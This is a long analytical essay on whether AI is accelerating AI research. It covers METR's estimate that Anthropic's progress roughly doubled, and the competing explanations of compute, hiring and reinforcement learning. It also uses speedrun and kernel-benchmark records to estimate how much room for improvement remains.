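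On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%.

Stricter scoring leaves more room for scores to rise. If mistakes are random, a model that is right 96% of the time will get four answers in a row right 85% of the time, and one that is right 98% of the time will do so 92% of the time. The gap grows from two points to seven, but the difference in log-odds barely changes, so in this example stricter scoring mostly stretches the scale.

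Stricter scoring adds information when mistakes aren't random. A model that always fails the same 4% of questions and a model that fails a random 4% on each try both score 96% on a single try. If a question counts as correct only when the model gets it right on all four of four tries, the first model still scores 96%, while the second scores about 85%.

*Humanity's First Exam* can't yet show whether progress has sped up, because there are no past scores to compare. It also isn't a fair sample of easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only groups of questions where at least one of five models got the original question wrong at least once in four tries. Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, so better vision alone could use up most of the remaining room for improvement.

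### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a more recent acceleration concerns a single company, Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's records and held about 15 interviews. The team's sources included benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

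METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which METR estimates has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

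The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding newer internal models raised Anthropic's published estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

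Epoch's public scores partly support the finding. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. But no Claude model in Epoch's data had beaten Fable 5 by 1 September, and extending the second period to that date reduces the ratio to 1.3.

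The data may also contain a one-off jump. The Mythos models belong to a new family above Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the scores fitted a jump at the first Mythos model followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay agrees with METR that a jump alone can't explain the scores. But a company can't introduce a larger family of models every few months, so the gain from the jump may not recur.

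METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but accepts that other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. The public can't check this figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Globaia, METR also acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

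### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.

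In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be above two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

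Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document from the previous day says Anthropic doesn't consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain. The statements are compatible because the document concerns a single model, while the announcement concerns where the company's research is heading.

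The announcement therefore doesn't confirm METR's estimate. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but Anthropic says only that it expects progress of that kind.

### Compute, staff and new methods

A company's models can improve faster because it trains them with more computing power, runs more experiments, hires more researchers, finds a better training method, or gets more work from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but the compute Anthropic uses for experiments still might.

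Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. One model that Tadepalli uses is

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

where labour includes work by both people and AI. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the extra progress on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% would leave AI responsible for 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

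Whether to subtract the extra compute depends on why Anthropic bought it. If Anthropic added chips only because AI gave researchers more ideas to test, the resulting progress wouldn't have happened without AI. If it would have bought the chips anyway as its income grew, they are a separate cause of the progress.

Hiring is less likely to explain most of the speedup. In the same model, doubling the research staff makes progress only 1.46 times as fast. To double the pace by hiring alone, Anthropic would have needed about 3.5 times as many equally productive researchers, on top of the growth that produced the earlier trend. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up the research this much.

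A new training method, large-scale reinforcement learning, is a more serious alternative explanation for the faster progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Anthropic may have benefited from the method a year later than OpenAI.

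Epoch's scores give this argument some support. OpenAI also has strong coding agents, so if agents had doubled the pace of research, its models' progress might have sped up a second time. Their rate of improvement rose only slightly, from 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5 to 16.5 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. OpenAI's unreleased models could have improved faster, though. METR had access to internal evidence about the cause at Anthropic, and the public scores can't rule out METR's explanation.

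Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has sped up research but also thinks reinforcement learning allowed the same amount of effort to produce more progress. If so, both automation and reinforcement learning contributed to the acceleration.

### How much faster researchers would have to be

Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour would have to rise to four to nine times its previous level, the square of the speedup in methods.

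Each new idea also tends to take more work than the last, so help from automation has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra therefore puts the current figure at about ten, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about twelve.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be evidence for that. The staff figure is a self-report, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup of a small training program doesn't settle the question either, because the size of that gain depends heavily on the starting code.

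A tenfold estimate is also far above the 1.8-fold advantage Fable 5 had over Opus 4.6 in METR's November pilot. But the pilot had no group working without AI, and Anthropic's staff can use stronger internal models on many kinds of work.

### Separating the causes

Anthropic could measure the contribution of training compute by repeating its October 2025 training recipe with its current compute. Any remaining difference between the resulting model and a current one would come from new methods. The company could also add the new methods one at a time to see which mattered most. But these tests wouldn't show whether AI or people were responsible for the new methods, or how much longer people would have taken to find them without AI.

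Even complete data on staff, compute and AI use wouldn't determine a single correct share of faster progress to attribute to AI, because the effects of these inputs multiply. Suppose AI raises effective labour fourfold while experiment compute doubles. In Tadepalli's model, progress becomes 2.9 times as fast. With AI but no extra compute, it would have been 2.1 times as fast, which is 59% of the increase. With the extra compute but no AI, it would have been 1.4 times as fast, so removing AI eliminates 81% of the increase. Anyone who claims that AI caused 80% of an acceleration therefore needs to specify whether they are measuring the effect of adding AI alone or of removing it from the combination.

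Comparing companies could partly test whether automation or reinforcement learning is the main cause. If it is automation, progress should speed up wherever researchers start using similar agents in similar ways, even at companies that adopted large-scale reinforcement learning long before. If it is reinforcement learning, the timing of the speedup should depend more on when each company adopted it. This comparison would need private data from several companies, because public scores leave out internal models and give little information about how much work agents do.

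In the most direct test, an AI company would randomly assign some research projects to use the newest AI and others to use an older model or none. It would then compare how far each project got with the same staff and compute. The company would have to stop ideas and code from passing between the groups and accept slower work on some projects for weeks or months. The result would apply to individual projects, so the company would still have to estimate how much their gains add to a finished model.

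## How to judge how much room is left

How impressive a benchmark gain is depends on how much room for improvement was left, which we can estimate in several ways. Results that the company Recursive published in June 2026 show why we need such an estimate. Recursive had used automated research on three benchmarks, and Socher (2026) presented the scores in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a talk for the company on 1 July.

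| Benchmark | Previous best | Recursive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanochat autoresearch script (bits per byte) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 | 2.8% lower |
| NanoGPT speedrun (seconds) | 79.7 | 77.5 | 2.8% lower |
| SOL-ExecBench (score) | 0.699 | 0.754 | 18% of the remaining gap |

SOL-ExecBench has 235 kernels for graphics chips. A score of 0.5 matches well-optimised PyTorch code, and 1.0 matches a calculated limit of the hardware. The previous best score was 0.699, which left a gap of 0.301, and Recursive closed 0.055 of that gap, or 18%. The other two figures are ordinary percentage reductions, calculated as 0.0263 ÷ 0.9372 for the loss and 2.2 ÷ 79.7 for the time.

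Recursive's nanochat program reaches the old loss 1.3 times as fast, a 23% cut in training time, compared with a 2.8% cut on the speedrun. But people had been tuning the speedrun for two years, while the nanochat script was three months old.

The 18% isn't comparable with either of the other two gains. The same result can be described as a 7.9% higher score, or as a 28% larger improvement over the PyTorch level of 0.5. To rank the three gains, we would need to know what share of the remaining gap each one closed, but only the kernels have a calculated ceiling. If the fastest possible speedrun took 70 seconds, Recursive would have closed 23% of the gap, more than on the kernels. If it took 5 seconds, the share would be 3%. The record has since reached 6.7 seconds, so the share was at most 3%, but nobody could have known that in June.

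### How far to trust the three results

Recursive has a strong incentive to report impressive numbers. The company had raised $650 million from investors including Nvidia, at a valuation of $4.65 billion (Chowdhry 2026, *Recursive*). Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS* announces a deal to build infrastructure for automated research. Recursive also chose which benchmarks to present, so we don't know whether its system failed on others.

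For nanochat, the system searched on H100 chips, but the final scores come from the newer B200. Each run lasts five minutes, so a faster chip allows more training, which lowers the loss even if the method is no better. Recursive compared its program with the community's best on the B200, using ten random seeds, after removing tricks that had exploited the scoring. The 2.8% improvement therefore seems sound, but the score of 0.9109 isn't comparable with scores from H100s.

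On the speedrun, Recursive measured 77.5 seconds on one set of H100s and 77.3 on machines rented from the cloud company Modal. A June post by Wang (2026) gives 77.34. The official timing was still pending when Socher presented the result, and Bakouch's July figure of about 79 seconds suggests that the organisers hadn't added Recursive's result to the table by then. It's unclear whether they ever did.

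Official timing matters because run times vary between machines by more than the claimed gain. djdumpling timed the program that set the 81.8-second record at 80.4 seconds on H200 chips and 85.9 seconds on a rented H100 machine. That 5.5-second difference is two and a half times Recursive's claimed improvement.

Part of the nanochat gain came from tables of numbers for pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, which the model mixes into its attention layers through adjustable gates. ClassicLarry had tried triples and gates on the NanoGPT program in January and found that a plain table of pairs worked better. An idea that fails on one program can therefore still improve another, or work in a different version.

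### Limits set by the hardware

A kernel has a calculable limit because the task fixes what goes in and what must come out. The standard calculation, called a roofline, is

minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Suppose a kernel adds two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The chip has to read two matrices and write a third, moving about 403 megabytes in all. An H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes a second, so this takes at least 0.12 milliseconds. The additions take far less time, so memory bandwidth sets the limit.

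Even here the limit is an estimate. Chips rarely sustain their peak speed, so a score of 1.0 may be out of reach and the real headroom smaller than it looks. The headroom could also be larger, because a more efficient method might need fewer operations than the calculation assumes.

Recursive's gains by category don't simply depend on how much room was left. In the category where the previous best was lowest, at 0.637, it closed 24% of the gap. It closed only 6% where the previous best was 0.746, but 17% where it was 0.771. The size of the gap limits how much a score can improve, but it is a poor guide to how hard that improvement is to achieve.

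A training contest is harder to analyse because it fixes only the result. We can still calculate a minimum time for a given recipe. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so eight can perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵. *Modded-NanoGPT* gives the number of training tokens for the original program and for the October 2025 record. The table assumes 124 million parameters for both.

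| Recipe | Tokens | Operations | Minimum time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 10 billion | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 15.7 min | 45 min |
| October 2025 | 0.73 billion | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ | 69 s | 141 s |

In May 2024, this calculation would have given 15.7 minutes as the shortest possible time, but contestants reached 15.2 minutes less than five months later. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, would have lowered the limit to 7.8 minutes, and the record fell below that in November 2024. The 69-second limit lasted about a year at most, since the record was 39.9 seconds in late October 2026. Brunborg's 6.7 seconds is far below even the 8-bit version of that limit, 34 seconds.

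Each limit was calculated correctly, but for only one recipe, and contestants found recipes that needed fewer operations. In 6.7 seconds, eight H100s at their 16-bit peak could train a model of the usual size on only about 71 million tokens, less than a hundredth of what the original program used. Brunborg's program avoids much of this computation by looking up hints.

The calculation is more useful for judging how much time faster code alone could save. In October 2025 the program took about twice its minimum time, so faster code could at most have doubled its speed at the same precision, and larger gains had to come from changing the recipe. Much of the work in the four agent-credited records went into making the code faster.

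Even that bound leaves out the time chips spend exchanging data. After adding the table of token pairs, ClassicLarry wrote that communication between chips was overwhelmingly the bottleneck. With the table, the model had more parameters than training tokens. The six-operations rule doesn't fit such a model, because looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic. The chips still have to share the updates to the table, though.

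An obvious remedy is to send updates only for the rows a batch used. Another contributor, shenberg, tried this for the gradients, and the first version made training about 1.5 seconds slower. After optimisation it was still 0.2 seconds slower than sending everything. A calculation can therefore reveal waste that nobody yet knows how to remove.

### Fitting a curve to the records

Another approach ignores the hardware and extends the trend. A common curve for progress towards a limit is

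record time = floor + A × e^(−kt)

where t is time, k sets the pace and A is the starting distance from the floor. With a floor of zero, the record falls by the same percentage every month. With a floor of 60 seconds, only the part above 60 does.

The table shows both versions fitted to six records from July 2025 to May 2026, with A and k chosen to minimise the squared errors in seconds. The March record has no exact day, so the calculation uses the middle of the month. The last row is a forecast, which the fit didn't use.

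| Date | Record (s) | Fit with floor of 0 | Fit with floor of 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2025 | 172 | 178 | 181 |
| 10 September 2025 | 159 | 152 | 149 |
| 24 October 2025 | 141 | 135 | 131 |
| 20 January 2026 | 99 | 106 | 105 |
| March 2026 | 86 | 92 | 94 |
| 27 May 2026 | 81 | 76 | 83 |
| 27 October 2026 (forecast) | 40 | 50 | 70 |

The two curves fit about equally well. The typical error is 6.5 seconds with no floor and 8.1 seconds with a 60-second floor, a small difference for six data points. Both curves miss in the same pattern, which suggests that neither has the right shape. In late May the 60-second floor would probably have seemed more plausible, because progress had slowed and that curve came closer to the latest record. Five months later the record was 20 seconds below that floor.

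The curves disagree most about future records, which are what we want to predict. A floor has little effect on records far above it, so the early records contain almost no information about where it is. The later records contain more, but a slowdown in them can have other causes. Only about two records a month appeared in the spring of 2026, compared with nearly eight during the winter, and a curve fitted to dates can't distinguish a program that is close to its limit from one that fewer people are working on. Some observers mistook the stall of early 2025, at three minutes, for saturation, and a curve fitted then would have led to the same mistake.

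### Does each gain cost more than the last?

Replacing dates with effort removes part of this problem. METR uses an equation from the economist Charles Jones's work on research and growth:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

Here A is efficiency, which on the speedrun means training speed, and R is the amount of research. The exponent β determines how quickly research becomes less productive as efficiency rises. If β is 0, an hour of work produces the same percentage gain at any speed. If β is 1, each doubling of speed halves the percentage gain from an hour of work.

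METR estimates that a 1% gain consistently took about $2,500 of human work as the time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Speed doubled while the cost of a 1% gain stayed about the same, so 2^β ≈ 1 and β is close to zero. By this measure, the contest showed no sign of running out of room for improvement.

METR used an AI model to estimate the effort behind each record, and the estimates averaged 13 hours with a standard deviation of 8. With 64 records spread over roughly a doubling of speed, that scatter alone leaves β uncertain by about 0.6 in either direction. Errors in the model's estimates add to that uncertainty, and METR calls its conclusion about the trend very weak.

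The effort needed for each improvement can also stay stable while ideas become scarcer. The contributors METR interviewed said that better tools and intuition had roughly offset the shrinking supply of ideas. AI assistants may also have saved them time.

The result also depends heavily on the starting date. Before about record 19, a 1% gain cost only around $200. After that point, the program was typically about 5.8 times as fast, and a 1% gain cost 12.5 times as much. Solving 5.8^β = 12.5 gives a β of about 1.4, which means steeply diminishing returns.

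METR excludes the early records because contestants were mostly using ideas that other researchers had already developed. It estimates that a 1% gain takes about 2 hours with an existing idea and roughly eight times as long with a new one. But this means the average time per gain can also jump when published ideas run low, even if neither kind of idea has become harder to find.

Suppose AI gave research labour a one-time, permanent tenfold increase in productivity. If β were 0, the record would fall ten times as fast indefinitely. If β were 1.4, the pace would return to its old level after speed had risen about fivefold, since 5.2^1.4 is about 10. Labour would then have to keep getting more productive to sustain the faster pace.

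The speedrun's first fifteenfold speedup took under eight months and involved changes to nearly every part of the program, including the optimizer, attention, number formats and code. Agents working on the most advanced models at a large AI company may have less room for improvement, because companies have already spent heavily on improving their training recipes, while few people had tried to tune the one the speedrun started from.

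The wider history of AI also suggests diminishing returns. By some estimates, training efficiency improved about threefold a year while the research workforce also grew about threefold a year and computing power fivefold. In METR's equation, progress stays steady only if R grows as fast as A^β. If R counts labour alone, R and A both grew about threefold a year, so β is about 1. If easy gains had been plentiful, efficiency should have risen that fast without so much extra labour and computing power.

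β does not directly measure how much room is left, because the equation sets no upper limit on efficiency. A higher β only means that efficiency grows more slowly. A contest could therefore have a β of zero until shortly before it reached its limit. METR doubts that the cost would stay stable over a wider range than it studied.

### Testing one direction at a time

The Yale students' work on the speedrun included a test that takes less compute and covers only a single change. They added a number to the program, set it so that it had no effect at first, and let training adjust it. If the number stays about where it started, there is probably little to gain from that change.

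They first did this with the sharpness of attention in each head. Within 200 steps, training had returned nearly every value to about 1, which has no effect. They then tested the change that led to their record, in which each head learns how much repeated information to remove. In three layers, the values rose from 0 to an average of 0.57 and varied widely between heads.

The test takes only one run and a few dozen extra parameters, but it can mislead. One layer had small values, so the students assumed it didn't need the change, but leaving that layer out brought no improvement. The test also covers only changes someone has thought of. djdumpling describes the program as close to the best possible along the directions people had already explored, and the record came from a new direction.

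### When gains are smaller than the noise

A benchmark can become useless for measuring progress well before it reaches its ceiling, because contestants can no longer tell real improvements from luck. The number of runs needed to compare two programs is about

runs of each program ≈ 20 × (σ ÷ δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference. The factor of 20 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at a significance level of p<0.01. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs.

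djdumpling reports the figures needed to apply this to the speedrun. The final loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0014. Removing 30 of the program's 1,440 scheduled steps saved 1.64 seconds but raised the loss by 0.00375. A 1% cut in time, about 0.8 seconds, is therefore worth a loss reduction of about 0.0018. The cost column uses the price that Willison quotes for nanochat, about $24 an hour for eight H100s, and leaves out the time for compiling the program.

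| Gain in training time | Equivalent change in loss | Runs of each program | Cost of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0037 | 3 | $3 |
| 1% | 0.0018 | 12 | $13 |
| 0.5% | 0.0009 | 47 | $50 |
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | 1,170 | $1,250 |

Using METR's estimate of the human cost, a 0.1% gain is worth $250, a fifth of what it costs to confirm. The value of a gain equals the cost of confirming it at about 0.17%. Smaller improvements may still exist, but testing them one by one costs more than they are worth. A contestant could test ten small changes together, but some might be harmful, and the test wouldn't show which.

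Changes that only make the code faster don't affect the loss, so the number of runs needed to detect them depends on how much the running time varies. On djdumpling's machine it varied by 0.13%, and detecting a 0.1% gain would take about 34 runs of each program. ClassicLarry's six runs varied by 0.6%, mainly because two took about a second longer than the others. At that level of noise, detecting the same gain would take about 700 runs of each program. Machines with steadier running times can therefore restore some of a benchmark's usefulness without changing its rules.

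Better experiments can also help. Some of Prime Intellect's agents, for example, compared runs that used the same seed, though a gain on one seed may not hold on others.

People also mistake luck for progress. A week after ClassicLarry's January record, the contributor kroggen said in the same discussion that removing an older component made training faster. ClassicLarry replied that in earlier tests without that component, the loss had suddenly risen in about one run in five. Kroggen ran more tests and withdrew the claim, saying the first result was a lucky run.

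Organisers can protect a contest from such errors by requiring a minimum improvement. *Record submissions*, a guide to OpenAI's Parameter Golf, says a new record must beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (the unit of loss) at p<0.01. On the NanoGPT speedrun, a loss difference of 0.005 is worth about 2.2 seconds, or 2.7%. With the same margin, Recursive's gain would only just have qualified, and the typical record since mid-2025, at about 1.3%, would not have. However, a strict margin can also make a contest look finished while many smaller improvements remain.

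### Do the gains survive in larger models?

A contest can also have plenty of room left for improvements that are of no use elsewhere. If the remaining improvements work only for one small model and one target loss, we can learn little about AI research from further records. We can use the speedrun's history to check, to some extent, how much carries over.

The second track, whose model has about 350 million parameters, provides one check. In January 2025, its organiser scaled up the existing small-model recipe, which cut the larger model's training time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, making it 11.9 times faster. By then, training the small model had become 15 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, about 90% of that gain carried over to the larger model.

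An earlier test used a model about 12 times as large. *Modded-NanoGPT* reports that the October 2024 recipe, scaled to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. Training cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, a 2.5-fold reduction. The small program had become 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast by that date, so about 70% of its gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, carried over to the larger model.

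These checks suggest that most of the early gains were real improvements in training, though they helped somewhat less in larger models. The checks used different recipes and targets, so they don't establish how quickly the benefit shrinks with size. They also predate most of the recent records, which involve finer tuning. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, expects some methods not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the model, such as the limit on its raw scores. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter model is much smaller than the largest ones.

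Muon has the best record of working outside the contest. METR notes that developers have used it in GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. It is a general method for updating weights, whereas several of the changes METR's agents made in July depended on the contest's exact target. Counting the seconds saved does not distinguish between these two kinds of gain.

Long-run estimates of efficiency offer another way to compare small models with large ones. METR cites two analyses of the improvement since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. Parker Whitfill estimates that training on the same hardware has become 707 times as fast, and Hans Gundlach estimates that the cost has fallen by a factor of about 75. Despite the gap between these figures, both analyses find that the number of operations needed has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

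Over seven years, that rate gives a factor of 27 to 41. Whitfill's estimate leaves a further factor of roughly 17 to 26 to be explained by other sources, which include faster number formats and better attention code. Gundlach's estimate leaves a factor of only 2 to 3. The two estimates therefore differ mostly in how much faster chips now run the same operations, and much less in how far the recipes have improved.

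Karpathy's figures for the largest GPT-2 are broadly similar. As Willison quotes them, the training cost fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. Part of the drop comes from cheaper computing. If the price of computation fell tenfold, better methods and data account for the remaining factor of about 59, or 1.8-fold a year. Nanochat borrowed heavily from the speedrun, so at least some of the speedrun's improvements helped a model more than ten times as large.

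The 700-fold improvement shows that earlier programs were far from their limits. METR finds the improvement reassuring, as a sign that many more efficiencies probably remain. But a long series of past gains is equally consistent with current programs being close to their limits, and some of the gains, such as the switch to 16-bit numbers, can happen only once.

The yearly factor of 1.6 to 1.7 is also well below the threefold improvement that some estimates give for AI training in general. Part of the difference may come from better training text, which the speedrun holds fixed. Scale may also contribute. METR cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as models grow, such as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The benefit of such an innovation might look small in a contest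 for small models.

The speedrun's short training runs can make good ideas look unhelpful in the same way. AdEMAMix, one of the optimizers that were too slow for the Yale students, keeps a running average with a memory of about 10,000 steps, so it could fail in the contest and still be useful in a longer run. djdumpling thinks some of the failed optimizers might set a record on the medium track.
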